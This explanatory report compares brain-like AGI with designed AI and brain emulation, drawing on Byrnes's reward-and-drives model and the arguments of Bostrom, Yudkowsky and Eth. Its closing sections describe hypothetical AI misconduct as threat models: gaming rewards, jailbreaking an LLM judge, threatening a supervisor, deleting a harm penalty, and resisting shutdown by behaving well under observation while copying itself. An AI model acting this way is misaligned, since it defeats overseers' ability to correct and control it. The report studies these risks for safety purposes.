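# Is brain-like AI a safer or a more dangerous route to general AI?

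## What makes an AI brain-like and who has tried to build one

Brain-like AI is artificial intelligence that learns and makes decisions on principles similar to those of the human brain. Some researchers expect it to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work people can do. They disagree about whether brain-like AGI would be safer or more dangerous than other kinds.

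Both sides start from the observation that human brains are very capable and that most people care at least somewhat about others. Optimists infer that a machine built like a brain could also come to care. Pessimists reply that human kindness depends on particular inborn drives, and that engineers could copy everything that makes the brain capable while leaving those drives out. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, a private research foundation, partly shares both views. In a February 2026 interview with Liron, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, Byrnes put his probability of AI "doom" at ninety percent. But he also said he thought the technical problem has a solution, because the brain uses trial-and-error learning and planning, yet people mostly avoid becoming ruthless.

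*Alignment* means giving an AI the motives its designers intend. In *reinforcement learning*, a system learns by trial and error to get more of a numerical reward. The *reward function* is the rule that decides how much reward the system gets at each moment. For a chess program, the rule might be 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. A *large language model*, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns mostly by adjusting itself to predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of text. Developers then train it further, partly by reinforcement learning, to follow instructions and solve problems.

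### Three routes to general AI

Engineers could design an AGI from engineering or mathematical principles, with little use of biology. This report calls the result designed AI; some authors prefer "synthetic" or "de novo" AI. Whole brain emulation, at the other extreme, is a digital copy of one person's brain made from a detailed scan. If it worked, the copy would have that person's memories and character, good or bad.

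Brain-like AGI lies between the two. *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, Byrnes's series of posts, defines it as an AGI algorithm that uses principles of learning and cognition similar to the human brain's, without copying any particular person. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls systems that borrow elements from the brain without being biologically realistic neuromorphic AI (the word also describes a type of computer chip). Bostrom ranked this middle route as the riskiest, while the inventor Ray Kurzweil has long championed reverse-engineering the brain to build AI.

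The boundary between brain-like and designed AI is blurred, because nearly all modern AI draws partly on neuroscience. In a 1943 paper, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the neuron as a logic device that is either on or off, and showed that a network of such devices could do simple calculations. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) traces artificial neural networks back to that paper. Today's language models run on distant descendants of the McCulloch–Pitts network, yet few researchers would call them brain-like. A more useful way to compare systems is by which parts of the brain's design they share.

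### What engineers can borrow

An essay in the magazine Asterisk divides modern AI research into work on architectures, learning rules and training signals, and the same division fits the brain. An architecture is the set of parts and how they connect. A learning rule specifies how the connections change with experience. Training signals determine what the system learns to do. In an animal, they come largely from innate drives such as hunger, curiosity and the wish for company.

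According to the essay, AI researchers have substantially mastered the first two and have barely explored the third, which evolution seems to have developed extensively. Survival and reproduction come too late to teach a young animal anything, so brains reward intermediate things such as food, warmth, play and attention to faces. These drives differ between species even where the learning machinery is much the same, which is why, in the essay's example, squirrels learn to bury nuts and humans learn social deception.

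Most of the safety dispute is about these drives. A general learning algorithm can learn almost anything, so copying the cortex tells us little about what motives the resulting machine would have. Those would depend heavily on the reward function, so two brain-like AGIs with identical learning machinery but different rewards could end up with very different motives. Designers are free to choose the rewards. They could imitate human social drives, if anyone understood them well enough, or they could reward profit. Architecture and learning rules matter for safety too. A system that keeps learning after release, as brains do, could drift away from the behaviour its developers tested.

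### Hassabis and DeepMind

The best-known attempt to build AI with the help of neuroscience began at DeepMind, the London company that Demis Hassabis co-founded in 2010 and that Google later bought. Hassabis had a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience, and in the company's early days he gave talks with titles like "A systems neuroscience approach to building AGI". Systems neuroscience studies how whole circuits and regions of the brain work together. It appeals to AI builders because they can look for the brain's algorithms without simulating its cells.

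Asterisk describes DeepMind's 2013 Atari-playing system as perhaps the peak of this optimism. The program received the screen's pixels and the score, and learned by trial and error which joystick moves raised the score. It played seven games, beating earlier methods on six and an expert human player on three. Two of its components have close counterparts in the brain.

One was learning from errors in the prediction of reward. The network estimated a quantity Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. After each move it compared that estimate with what had just happened:

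δ = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The network raises its estimate when δ is positive, meaning things went better than expected, and lowers it when δ is negative. Some dopamine neurons behave much like δ. They fire in a burst when an animal gets an unexpected sip of juice. Once a light reliably precedes the juice, they fire at the light instead, and if the juice then fails to arrive, their firing dips at the moment it was due.

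The other component was experience replay. The program stored its recent experience and trained on random samples of it, so that it could learn many times from one event and did not over-learn from the last few seconds. The hippocampus, a brain structure essential to memory, also replays past experience.

Computer scientists devised this style of learning in the 1980s, before neuroscientists recognised its signature in dopamine cells, so part of neuroscience's contribution was reassurance that the method was worth pursuing. More important for safety, DeepMind borrowed the brain's learning rules but not its drives. The Atari system's reward was the game score, and nothing in it corresponded to hunger, fear or affection, so its success is almost no evidence about whether brain-like motives are safe.

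In 2017 Hassabis, Dharshan Kumaran, Christopher Summerfield and Matthew Botvinick set out the wider programme in "Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence", a review in the journal *Neuron*. They argued that studying the brain can suggest new algorithms and validate existing ones, since a technique that is also found in the brain is more likely to belong in a general intelligence. They treated biological plausibility as a guide, not a requirement. Their main examples of recent borrowing all concerned architecture or learning rules: attention, memory for specific episodes, working memory and the ability to learn new tasks without forgetting old ones.

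The proposal in the review that bears most directly on safety is "virtual brain analytics", Hassabis and his co-authors' name for using the equivalent of neuroscience methods to find out how artificial networks work. Neuroscientists record from single cells, image whole regions, and study what an animal can no longer do after damage to part of its brain. Experimenters have big advantages with artificial networks, because they can inspect every neuron and undo a "lesion". But researchers can apply the method just as well to a language model that isn't brain-like, so it gives no particular reason to prefer the brain-like route.

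Hassabis still describes his work on AI partly as a study of the mind. In an October 2026 interview with the *Wall Street Journal*, which 澎湃新闻 reported in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), he said the ultimate goal was to build AI and understand the mind, then use that to understand science. He also shortened his forecast for AGI from 3–5 years to 2–3 years. He still measures AGI against the brain, defining it as a system with all the cognitive capacities of the human mind.

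Hassabis sees original thought as the main ability AI still lacks. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) describes the "Einstein Test" he proposed in February 2026, which would give an AI all the scientific knowledge humanity had before 1901 and check whether it could derive, without hints, what Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity and the photoelectric effect. He does not find high scores on fixed benchmarks convincing evidence of general intelligence. In April he also named computing power as the biggest bottleneck, a problem more for engineers and chip makers than for neuroscientists.

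### Why the field turned to language models

By about 2020 many AI researchers had lost interest in the brain as a model. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, had argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that simple general methods with a lot of computing power keep beating systems with human insights built in. Details copied from the brain seemed to be another kind of built-in insight that AI didn't need.

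Language models use the transformer, a network design that owes little to the brain. Researchers found that the prediction error of these models falls along a smooth curve as developers add computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). Companies could therefore forecast roughly how much a larger model would improve before paying for it. Investors could expect nothing so predictable from neuroscience, and as Asterisk points out, knowledge of the brain was and remains primitive.

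Sutton's lesson counts against hand-built detail, but it does not rule out brain-like AI. A learning algorithm taken from the cortex could itself be a simple, general method that improves with more computing power, though the lesson does not settle whether it would beat the transformer. David Sussillo, a computational neuroscientist who spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs, discusses how neuroscience and AI drew apart in The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026). The magazine's introduction suggests that AI may help neuroscience in the short term and may still learn from it in the long term.

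A few teams have kept betting on designs closer to the brain:

- Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs) to build "world models", systems that learn to predict the consequences of actions and use the predictions to plan. LeCun does not set out to copy anatomy, but his overall plan for AGI overlaps substantially with Byrnes's picture of the brain.
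- The Thousand Brains Project grew out of the work of Jeff Hawkins, co-founder of the company Numenta. Hawkins holds that the cortex consists of thousands of similar columns, each of which learns its own models of objects through movement and then compares results with its neighbours. The project writes open-source software on that principle.
- The Astera Institute supports research that joins neuroscience to AGI, and also employs Byrnes. He is not trying to build a brain-like AGI. He works on which reward functions would make one safe if somebody else does.

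All three efforts are small beside the spending on language models.

### Whether language models will get there first

If language models become AGI before anyone reproduces the brain's algorithms, the safety of brain-like AI may seem a side issue. The Asterisk essay, though sympathetic to Byrnes, concedes that we would then not learn much about AI safety from his model of the brain.

Byrnes expects otherwise. In February 2026 he told Liron that language models draw their power mainly from imitation. In a situation resembling one in their training data, they do what a human did next. He said that brains draw their power from reinforcement learning and planning, which lets people found companies and invent sciences that no one could have shown them. He predicted that language models would struggle more the further a task was from their data. He had stopped saying that they would "plateau",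 since chess engines keep improving at chess without becoming general, and instead claimed that language models will always fall short of the brain in certain ways. Asked about their recent progress, he admitted that he would probably have been surprised by how powerful they had become.

Another of his reasons concerns continual learning. A language model's network stops changing once training ends, though the model can still use notes and documents it is given, whereas a person's brain keeps changing for life. Byrnes doubts that developers can turn the later stages of language-model training into real continual learning, according to a remark that a commenter quotes on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

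Results from 2026 have weakened the argument from novelty. By August, the mathematician Collas (2026) had written in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* that language models had begun to refute long-standing conjectures and solve long-open problems for a few thousand dollars of computing. In September, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can "blow up", producing infinite speeds, under a smooth outside force. This had been one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

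The originality of that proof is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had spent a year on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, putting their drafts into OpenAI's coding tool as they went. According to *anaguma's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, Buckmaster worried that OpenAI's model might have been trained on those sessions. OpenAI denies having seen the work. If he were right, the proof would be weaker evidence of original thought, but it would take many such cases to explain away a year of results across different fields.

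On 4 December 2026, Byrnes repeated in *My AGI safety research* (2026) that the "secret sauce" of human intelligence is a fairly uniform learning algorithm centred on the cortex, and that this algorithm is different from language models and more powerful. He noted that he had copied the passage from the previous year with minor updates.

His February claim, at least in its broad form, now looks wrong for mathematics, but it may hold up better in other fields. A computer can check a proof, so developers can reward a model for correct work millions of times, whereas there is no such check for running a company for ten years. The claim about continual learning is also mostly unaffected, because proving a theorem in a few days does not require a system to keep learning for years. Whether AGI requires continual learning depends partly on the definition of AGI. 程 jokes that a rival company's AGI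 had already arrived the month before Hassabis gave his latest forecast.

Brain-like AGI could be close even if Byrnes is right about language models. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues this using Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that something which has lasted some number of years will probably last about as long again. In a common version, something of age a has an a/(a + t) chance of surviving another t years, so the chance that it has ended reaches 25 percent when t equals a/3. Transformers are nine years old and deep learning is about sixteen, so by that rule there is a one-in-four chance of an equally large advance within roughly three to five years. This is a crude way to forecast research, and a commenter on the post expects no all-out search for a new paradigm until scaling stalls. Still, the estimate is close to the date by which Hassabis expects AGI anyway.

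Brain-like AI could still matter even if language models lead to AGI first. Developers already use reinforcement learning to make these models better at long tasks, and the more they rely on it, the more the choice of reward matters, as it does in Byrnes's account of the brain. An AGI that began as a language model could also help its makers work out the brain's algorithms or find better ones, so a later, more powerful AGI might be brain-like.

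## Why a half-understood copy of the brain may be the riskiest route

Bostrom ranked neuromorphic AI as the most dangerous route mainly because engineers could get it to work without understanding it. He made the case at length in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) and more briefly in an article for the news site The Conversation.

Copying features of a working system usually takes much less understanding than building one from the ground up. A team might combine a learning network modelled on the cortex with a memory modelled on the hippocampus, find that the result was intelligent, and still have no theory of how it would behave with ten times the computing power. In The Conversation, Bostrom compared this to copying a classmate's exam answers instead of working them out. He wanted the makers of the first human-level AI to be able to prove theorems about what it would do as it grew more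 intelligent. He objected to brute force for the same reason, because genetic algorithms, which produce programs by random variation and selection, could also produce a working mind that nobody understood.

Whole brain emulation involves even more copying. Its makers would have to know how each type of neuron behaves, but they might never learn how thinking works. However, a faithful copy of a person should have that person's motives, whereas a machine assembled from borrowed parts would not have human motives by default.

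Designed AI would not have these motives by default either. So missing motives can explain why neuromorphic AI might be worse than emulation, but only the lack of understanding explains why it might be worse than designed AI. Bostrom was also comparing averages, and he had no doubt that some designed AIs would be less safe than some neuromorphic ones.

Daniel Eth graphed the ranking in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), plotting expected safety against similarity to the human brain. One line slopes down because a more brain-like system is messier and so harder to align with the values its designers choose. A second line curves up because a very close copy of the brain contains human values such as compassion. Together they make a J, with designed AI at the left end, neuromorphic AI at the bottom of the dip, and emulation at the top right.

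Eth drew the curve from reasoning, not measurements, so the depth of the dip is a guess. A bigger weakness is that the curve puts similarity to the brain on a single axis, though machines can resemble the brain in different ways. A machine with a copied cortex but no innate drives and one with copied social drives but an ordinary artificial network could both count as half brain-like, yet the second might be much more likely to care about people. If kindness depends on a fairly small set of mechanisms, a partial copy that included them might avoid the dip.

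### Earlier warnings

Six years before Bostrom's book, Eliezer Yudkowsky criticised AI researchers who hoped to succeed by making their systems resemble the brain. Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). His November 2008 post *Failure by Analogy* argued that a machine's likeness to a brain is no reason to expect it to think. Inventors had built flying machines that flapped their wings like birds, but these stayed on the ground. The Wright brothers' aeroplane flew because its wings pushed air downward, and they could have explained this to someone who had never seen a bird. Yudkowsky wanted AI researchers to explain their designs in the same way, without pointing to the brain.

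One commenter answered that a precise enough simulation of a bird would fly in a simulated sky, so a precise enough simulation of a brain should think. This is a good defence of emulation but a weaker one of neuromorphic AI, which differs from the brain in many ways, any of which might matter.

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in December with *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*. He complained that rival schools of AI all hoped to build intelligence without understanding it. He conceded that some of their methods would work with enough resources, though one might need a computer the size of the Moon. But he expected work without insight to be slow and tedious.

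Both posts are mostly about whether such methods would succeed. Yudkowsky dealt with safety in a book chapter of the same year, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", where he objected that neural networks are opaque to their users and that the researchers who developed them had not been thinking about how to make a powerful AI friendly.

Since then, neural networks have succeeded much faster than the two posts suggested they would, and they are still opaque. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that people can understand intelligence in principle, but acknowledges that they are far from doing so today.

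The success of opaque networks also weakens Bostrom's ranking. He was comparing neuromorphic AI with AI designed from first principles. The developers of a language model write the training program, but training then sets billions of numbers that nobody chose or can fully interpret. In Bostrom's scheme this is close to brute force, which he disliked for the same reason as neuromorphic AI. His argument is still a good reason to prefer a mathematically understood AI, if anybody knew how to build one, to a brain-like AI, but it is a much weaker reason to prefer a language model.

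### Copying a whole brain first

If partial copies are so risky, it is natural to ask whether researchers should aim for a complete one. Many people around the Singularity Institute once thought so. Anna Salamon, in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, reported an informal poll at a 2009 workshop in which the vast majority of participants expected emulation to be a safer way into AGI. She suggested three ways it could help:

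- Psychologists already know a lot about people, which would help in choosing whom to copy and in designing institutions that gave the copies good incentives.
- Emulations could run fast and in many copies, so they could keep watch on later AIs that were less human.
- They would get a lot of thinking done for each unit of computing power, which would favour careful theory over brute force when they came to design other AIs.

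Two years later, a similar group leaned the other way. Salamon and Luke Muehlhauser, also of the institute, wrote a report on a workshop held after the 2011 Singularity Summit, and the LessWrong thread *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress toward a positive Singularity?* quotes it. The group's best guess was that humanity should not speed up emulation technology, because work on it would, if anything, bring superintelligence sooner. The participants had little confidence in the alternative, giving a roughly 14% chance of a good outcome if designed AI came first. Salamon and Muehlhauser acknowledged many shortcomings in the group's method of estimating, so the figure mainly shows how pessimistic the participants were.

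Bostrom examined three supposed advantages of emulation in *Superintelligence* and doubted each of them.

An emulation's abilities should be easier to predict than a new AI's, because people have long experience of what human minds can and cannot do. Bostrom accepted this for an unmodified emulation. But its owners would want to improve it, and nobody knows how a human mind would respond to being sped up and rewired. Careful programmers could at least design a new AI to stay understandable as it changed.

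A copy of the brain also might not inherit human motives. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter, notes that capturing a person's values might take a more accurate emulation than doing useful work would. A company could therefore have a saleable product before it had a trustworthy one. Even a perfect copy might not be safe, because some people are selfish or cruel, and someone with a record of behaving well might act differently with superhuman intelligence and a chance to take over the world.

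The third claim is that emulation would lead to a slower *takeoff*, the rise from roughly human-level machines to far more powerful ones. Bostrom saw reasons it might, such as emulation's greater need for computing power, but did not find them conclusive. In *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* (2014), Katja Grace gave a reason to expect a faster takeoff. Technologies normally improve in small steps because people have to invent each improvement. Emulation would be more like stealing a finished technology, so the last bit of progress in scanning could produce a sudden jump in ability.

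Bostrom also objected that even if the first emulations are harmless, humanity would still face a second dangerous transition, to designed AI. He thought designed AI would eventually be more powerful than emulations because it need not keep the brain's structure. If designed AI came first, humanity would face only one dangerous transition, since a mature AI would make emulation obsolete for almost every purpose.

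Emulations might make the second transition safer by helping to manage it. In Bostrom's example, a project with a six-month lead runs cooperative, patient emulations at 100,000 times human speed, which gives them fifty thousand years of thinking time to work on controlling AI before any competitor catches up. He concluded that emulation would probably reduce the risk from designed AI, but that the total risk across both transitions was very unclear. He thought developing emulation first should appeal only to people who are quite pessimistic about humanity's ability to manage the arrival of AI unaided.

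Eth was pessimistic about AI designed from scratch. Its designers would have to work out both how to specify human values and how to give the AI the values they chose, and he saw no obvious way to define fairness or happiness. An emulation would start with some grasp of both concepts. The brain tolerates small faults, so minor copying errors might do little harm, and psychiatrists could screen emulations for antisocial tendencies. A bad emulation would also be easier to stop, at least early on, because it would have roughly human ability, and none of the seven billion people alive when Eth wrote had taken over the world.

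His main argument was that, in the second transition, fast, intelligent and carefully chosen emulations would be better than ordinary people at designing a safe AI. If they failed, ordinary people would probably have failed too. The emulations could also give far more feedback to an AI learning human values.

Eth's case is weakest on who would choose the people to emulate. He assumed that the public would want to copy unusually ethical people. But he also discussed the economist Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em*, which describes an economy where emulations do nearly all the work and firms copy whichever minds earn the most. Hanson expected these workers to be smart, patient and law-abiding, which would help with safety, but their world would be more competitive than ours, and firms racing to build AI might skip precautions. Language models have weakened another part of Eth's case since 2017.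 They can discuss fairness and happiness fluently, so describing human values to a machine no longer looks like the hard part, though getting the machine to act on them still does.

### When a push for emulation falls short

Bostrom thought researchers who aim for emulation might well get neuromorphic AI instead, a possibility the comparison so far has left out. To emulate a brain, they would have to collect a huge amount of anatomical data and build working models of cortical networks. Along the way they might learn how the brain stores memories or represents concepts, and an AI company could use that long before anyone had a complete copy. In The Conversation, he judged this spillover probable and expected the first emulations after it to be crude, distorted versions of a human mind.

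The 2011 workshop report also said neuromorphic AI would probably come before emulation. One commenter in the LessWrong thread disagreed, arguing that a working model of a neuron is as far from a mind as a transistor is from a designed AI. Another replied that evolution has already shaped neurons for building intelligence, that the brain is a working example of how to connect them, and that some of its subsystems are simple enough to simulate early. The reply is more convincing because a useful AI needs only some of what a complete emulation needs. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a similar point in the 2014 reading group. He said that learning principles from the brain and copying it in detail lie on a continuum, so researchers could get a lot from the brain before emulation became affordable.

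Some invented figures show how much depends on this. Suppose the risk of disaster is 20% if designed AI comes first and 40% if neuromorphic AI does. Suppose emulation carries a 5% risk, and designed AI that arrives afterwards carries only 10% because the emulations help to manage it. The whole emulation path then has a risk of

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.145, or 14.5%.

If a push for emulation produces emulation with probability p, and neuromorphic AI otherwise, the total risk is

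0.145p + 0.40(1 − p).

This is lower than 20% only if p is above about 78%. Success lowers the risk by 5.5 percentage points and failure raises it by 20, so success has to be about 3.6 times as likely as failure. On these numbers, anyone who agrees with the 2011 report that neuromorphic AI would probably come first should not pursue emulation.

Other assumptions give different answers. If emulations did nothing to make the second transition safer, its risk would stay at 20%, the total risk of the emulation path would be 24%, and backing emulation would be a mistake even if success were certain. If designed AI were as dangerous as neuromorphic AI, at 40%, and emulations halved that to 20%, the path's total risk would again be 24%, but backing emulation would be worthwhile however small its chance of success. The second case matters more than it did in 2014 because today's designed AI is not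 well understood.

Eth accepted the danger of spillover and looked for research that would help emulation more than neuromorphic AI. He proposed nanoscale neural probes, which would record from a living brain at a finer scale than single cells. Electron microscopes can map a brain's structure, but they require dead tissue in thin slices, so they cannot record its activity. Eth argued that much of the brain's computing happens inside cells and at the connections between them, and that an emulation would have to reproduce these processes while a neuromorphic AI could ignore them. Anders Sandberg and Bostrom had been more optimistic about slicing and scanning in their 2008 roadmap for emulation. They thought automated microscopes, combined with laboratory experiments on neurons, might be enough.

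Neither method has come close to a human brain. In 2024 the FlyWire Consortium published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, containing about half a billion connections. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, and a wiring diagram still leaves out much of how each cell behaves. If Hassabis is right that AGI is two or three years away, emulation is very unlikely to arrive first, unless governments hold AI back or AI greatly speeds up neuroscience. Partial knowledge of the brain could still reach AI companies in that time, which makes spillover the more pressing part of Bostrom's argument.

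### Kurzweil's case for reverse-engineering

Ray Kurzweil expects brain research to give engineers the understanding that Bostrom fears they will skip. In *How to Create a Mind* (2012), he described the neocortex, the large outer part of the human brain, as a hierarchy of about 300 million pattern recognisers built on much the same plan. Engineers who learned that plan could write it in software. The Foresight Institute's *More Thoughts on the Singularity Summit* summarises his forecast: brain science and computing are advancing so fast that by some foreseeable date people will know how the brain works and have the computing power to emulate it.

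Brain research has sometimes led to this kind of understanding, as with dopamine and reward prediction. But Kurzweil's forecast doesn't settle whether the understanding or the product comes first. A company that had copied enough of the cortex to make money would have little reason to wait for a complete theory of it.

Kurzweil also addresses the worry about values in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He expects people to connect their brains directly to computers during the 2030s, and thinks AI that grows out of human civilisation and merges with people would reflect their values because it would be part of them. But he also expects human-level AI by 2029, so on his schedule AGI would exist for some years before many people had merged with it. Merging also might not keep people in charge. Bostrom wrote in The Conversation that machines can ultimately process far more information than any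 biological cortex, however enhanced. The machine part of a merged mind might soon do most of the thinking, and its motives would then matter as much as those of a separate AI.

In Mark O'Connell's *To Be a Machine*, Sandberg, who co-chaired the Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop*, calls Kurzweil's view of brain emulation too crude because it ignores the "subcortical mess of motivations". He means the drives that come from structures beneath the cortex. That is a little unfair, since Kurzweil's *How to Create a Mind* has a chapter on those older structures. But Kurzweil's plan is mainly to build a neocortex, and anyone who followed it would still have to decide what to put in place of the drives.

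## How a brain-like AI would get its motives

Byrnes's work centres on the drives that Sandberg accused Kurzweil of ignoring. He began publishing his series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* in 2022 and revised it in 2026. In its third post, *Two subsystems*, he divides the parts of the brain by whether they start life with useful content.

The *Learning Subsystem*, which makes up more than 90 percent of the brain by volume, starts without any motives. It includes the cortex, hippocampus, amygdala, cerebellum and striatum (a large structure beneath the cortex). Its learning rules and general layout are innate, but the quantities it adjusts as it learns start out random, so its outputs are useless to the animal at first. The *Steering Subsystem* consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. The genome builds specific instructions into it, such as to get goosebumps in the cold or back away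 from a precipice. This subsystem also supplies the reward signals that train the Learning Subsystem.

Both subsystems process the senses, and Byrnes thinks they have to. For example, mice are born with a brainstem circuit that makes them run from a dark shape expanding overhead, because it may be a hawk. The genome could not attach that reflex to the visual cortex, because the cortex learns its own patterns and the neurons that will represent a hawk can't be known in advance.

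The Steering Subsystem can detect sugar or cold but not debt or popularity, which makes it puzzling that people work for years to pay off a mortgage.

### How thoughts become attractive

Byrnes's solution is a set of circuits he calls *Thought Assessors*, mostly in the striatum and amygdala. Each one receives what the cortex is currently representing and learns to predict one innate reaction, such as salivation or the release of a stress hormone. The most important one predicts *valence*, a signal of whether the current thought is good or bad overall. A thought with positive valence tends to continue and lead to action, while one with negative valence gives way to another thought.

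When a child first eats cake, taste circuits in the brainstem respond to the sugar and produce a reward. The Thought Assessors then learn to predict that reward from the patterns active in the cortex, including the child's new concept of cake. Afterwards, the idea of cake and a plan to get some both have positive valence, even though the Steering Subsystem still contains nothing that represents cake.

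The Steering Subsystem often has no direct evidence about whether things are going well, so it uses the Thought Assessor's prediction. When evidence does arrive, such as food in the mouth, the Steering Subsystem overrides the prediction, and the Thought Assessor learns from the difference.

The textbook rule for this kind of learning resembles the one in DeepMind's Atari player, except that it values situations instead of actions:

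δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

As in the Atari rule, r is the reward just received, s′ is the next situation and γ discounts later rewards. V(s) is the learned estimate of future reward from the present situation, s. After each step, the learner adds a fraction of the prediction error, δ, to V(s).

Byrnes's example is a man who feels cold and goes upstairs for a sweater. Suppose the warmth is worth 10, γ is 0.9, every value estimate starts at zero, and the learner adds half of each error to the estimate. On the first trip, nothing rewarding happens between the decision to go and the climb, so δ is 0. When he puts the sweater on, δ is 10 + 0 − 0 = 10, and the value of climbing the stairs rises to 5. On the second trip, moving from the decision to the stairs gives δ = 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the value of deciding to go rises to 2.25. After many trips, climbing is worth 10 and deciding is worth 9.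 If he then finds that someone has borrowed the sweater, δ is −10, like the dip in dopamine when expected juice fails to arrive.

In this example value moves back one step per trip, which looks far too slow for a brain. People plan holidays a month ahead without having taken millions of earlier ones. Byrnes answers that the idea "I'm getting my sweater" stays active from the decision to the reward, so a single trip can train a Thought Assessor to predict warmth from that idea. He also thinks valence is closer to a prediction of the next clear reward than to a sum of all future rewards. In hindsight, forty seconds of pain from a stubbed toe does not seem twice as bad as twenty. So the equation shows how value spreads from outcomes to thoughts, but it is not his exact model of the circuit.

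### How well neuroscience supports the model

There is strong evidence for innate drive circuits. In the rodent hypothalamus, some small groups of cells control aggression and others control parenting. Byrnes also points to fruit flies, whose smell signals go both to the mushroom body, a learning centre, and to the lateral horn, which handles innate responses. Newborn babies turn towards faces before they have had time to learn why faces matter.

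Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* supports the general picture. Its author had proposed in 2016 that evolution gave the brain many specialised *cost functions* to train different parts of the cortex. A cost function is a rule that scores how badly a system is doing.

The evidence for the Thought Assessors is thinner, and Byrnes admits he has no conclusive proof of them. He finds it encouraging that the fibres leaving the relevant regions go in many directions, as one would expect if hundreds of predictors each had its own target, but this wiring would also fit many other theories.

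Many scientists reject the idea that the cortex learns from scratch. Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby think evolution equipped it with specialised ways of thinking. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in a 2019 paper, "A critique of pure learning", that most animal behaviour depends more on wiring specified by the genome than on clever learning. Byrnes complains that such arguments treat the brain as one thing. An animal's brainstem could produce a lot of innate behaviour even if its cortex starts out empty.

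His safety argument would still hold if he were partly wrong about this. If the cortex contained some innate knowledge, engineers would find it harder to copy, and a copy might have a few human tendencies. But the danger he describes would remain as long as the machine's motives depended mainly on rewards that its builders could replace.

### What programmers would put in the reward function

An AGI would need some innate drives just to become intelligent. Byrnes expects curiosity to be one of them, at least early in training. He thinks it may also need a drive to attend to people and language, because a system with undirected curiosity might spend forever finding patterns in clouds.

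Byrnes doubts that a brain-like AI would need human social drives. His main evidence is high-functioning sociopaths, a couple of whom he has known well. They understand science, make elaborate plans, and can answer questions about ethics correctly without being moved by the answers. Byrnes notes that even they seem to have some social drives, since they would rather manipulate people than toys. So they show that someone can be intelligent with very different social drives, but they are weaker evidence that intelligence is possible without any.

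Since nobody yet knows how to program compassion, Byrnes expects developers to copy the learning machinery, add curiosity, and then reward whatever they want done. Someone who wants an AI to make money, for example, would reward it for increasing a bank balance. This would work well at first but fail once the AI was clever enough to borrow the money or hack the bank.

In a July 2026 Q&A, Byrnes extended the argument to any AGI that chooses its actions by reinforcement learning or by *search* (comparing the predicted results of possible plans). These methods find ways to score highly, whether or not the programmer would approve. He cites a program that evolved to play a form of tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. It won by requesting moves so far away that its opponents ran out of memory and crashed.

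Byrnes tests a proposed reward by asking what an AI might do to maximise it ruthlessly. If a supervisor rewards good work by pressing a button, the AI could threaten the supervisor's children. If a language model judges the work, the AI has a reason to learn to fool it. Byrnes argues that a resourceful person whose pay depended on the judge's score would probably, given years to practise, become an expert at *jailbreaking*, or tricking a language model into breaking its rules. He considers other people's proposals to reward "cooperation" or "flourishing" too vague to assess, let alone program.

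A well-chosen reward function could still produce the wrong motives, because the AI acts on what its Thought Assessors have learned so far. Suppose the reward function includes a large penalty for harming people, but the AI has never harmed anyone. The penalty has never changed the Thought Assessors' estimates, so it does not affect what the AI currently wants. An AI that understood its own code might delete the penalty before it ever applied.

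Byrnes infers from human kindness that a safe reward function exists. But evolution produced the human one through trial and error over an enormous number of lifetimes. Drawing on an estimate by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Byrnes estimates that this took roughly a quadrillion times the computation needed to train GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model. No company can repeat that search, so people would have to work out a safe reward function themselves.

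By the end of 2024, Byrnes thought he had a plausible account of how compassion and norm-following might work in the brain. He spent 2025 trying to apply it to alignment and found the work hard, comparing it to wading through waist-deep mud. In his December 2026 review, he wrote that his main threat model was still the one he had held since 2019, which is that someone will eventually reverse-engineer the cortex's learning algorithm or invent something similar, and that superintelligence will follow.

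### Why correction might stop working

When an agent misbehaves, researchers normally switch it off, change the reward or the training environment, and try again. In one well-known case, an agent in a boat-racing game drove in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race. Its programmers could simply change how it earned points.

Byrnes expects this method to fail once an AI can plan well in the real world. If being shut down would stop the AI from getting what it wants, it will plan for that possibility, just as someone who thinks the cafeteria may be closed brings lunch. It might behave well under observation while copying itself to another computer. Until AIs can plan that well, developers could keep increasing their profits and giving impressive demonstrations without making any progress on the underlying problem.

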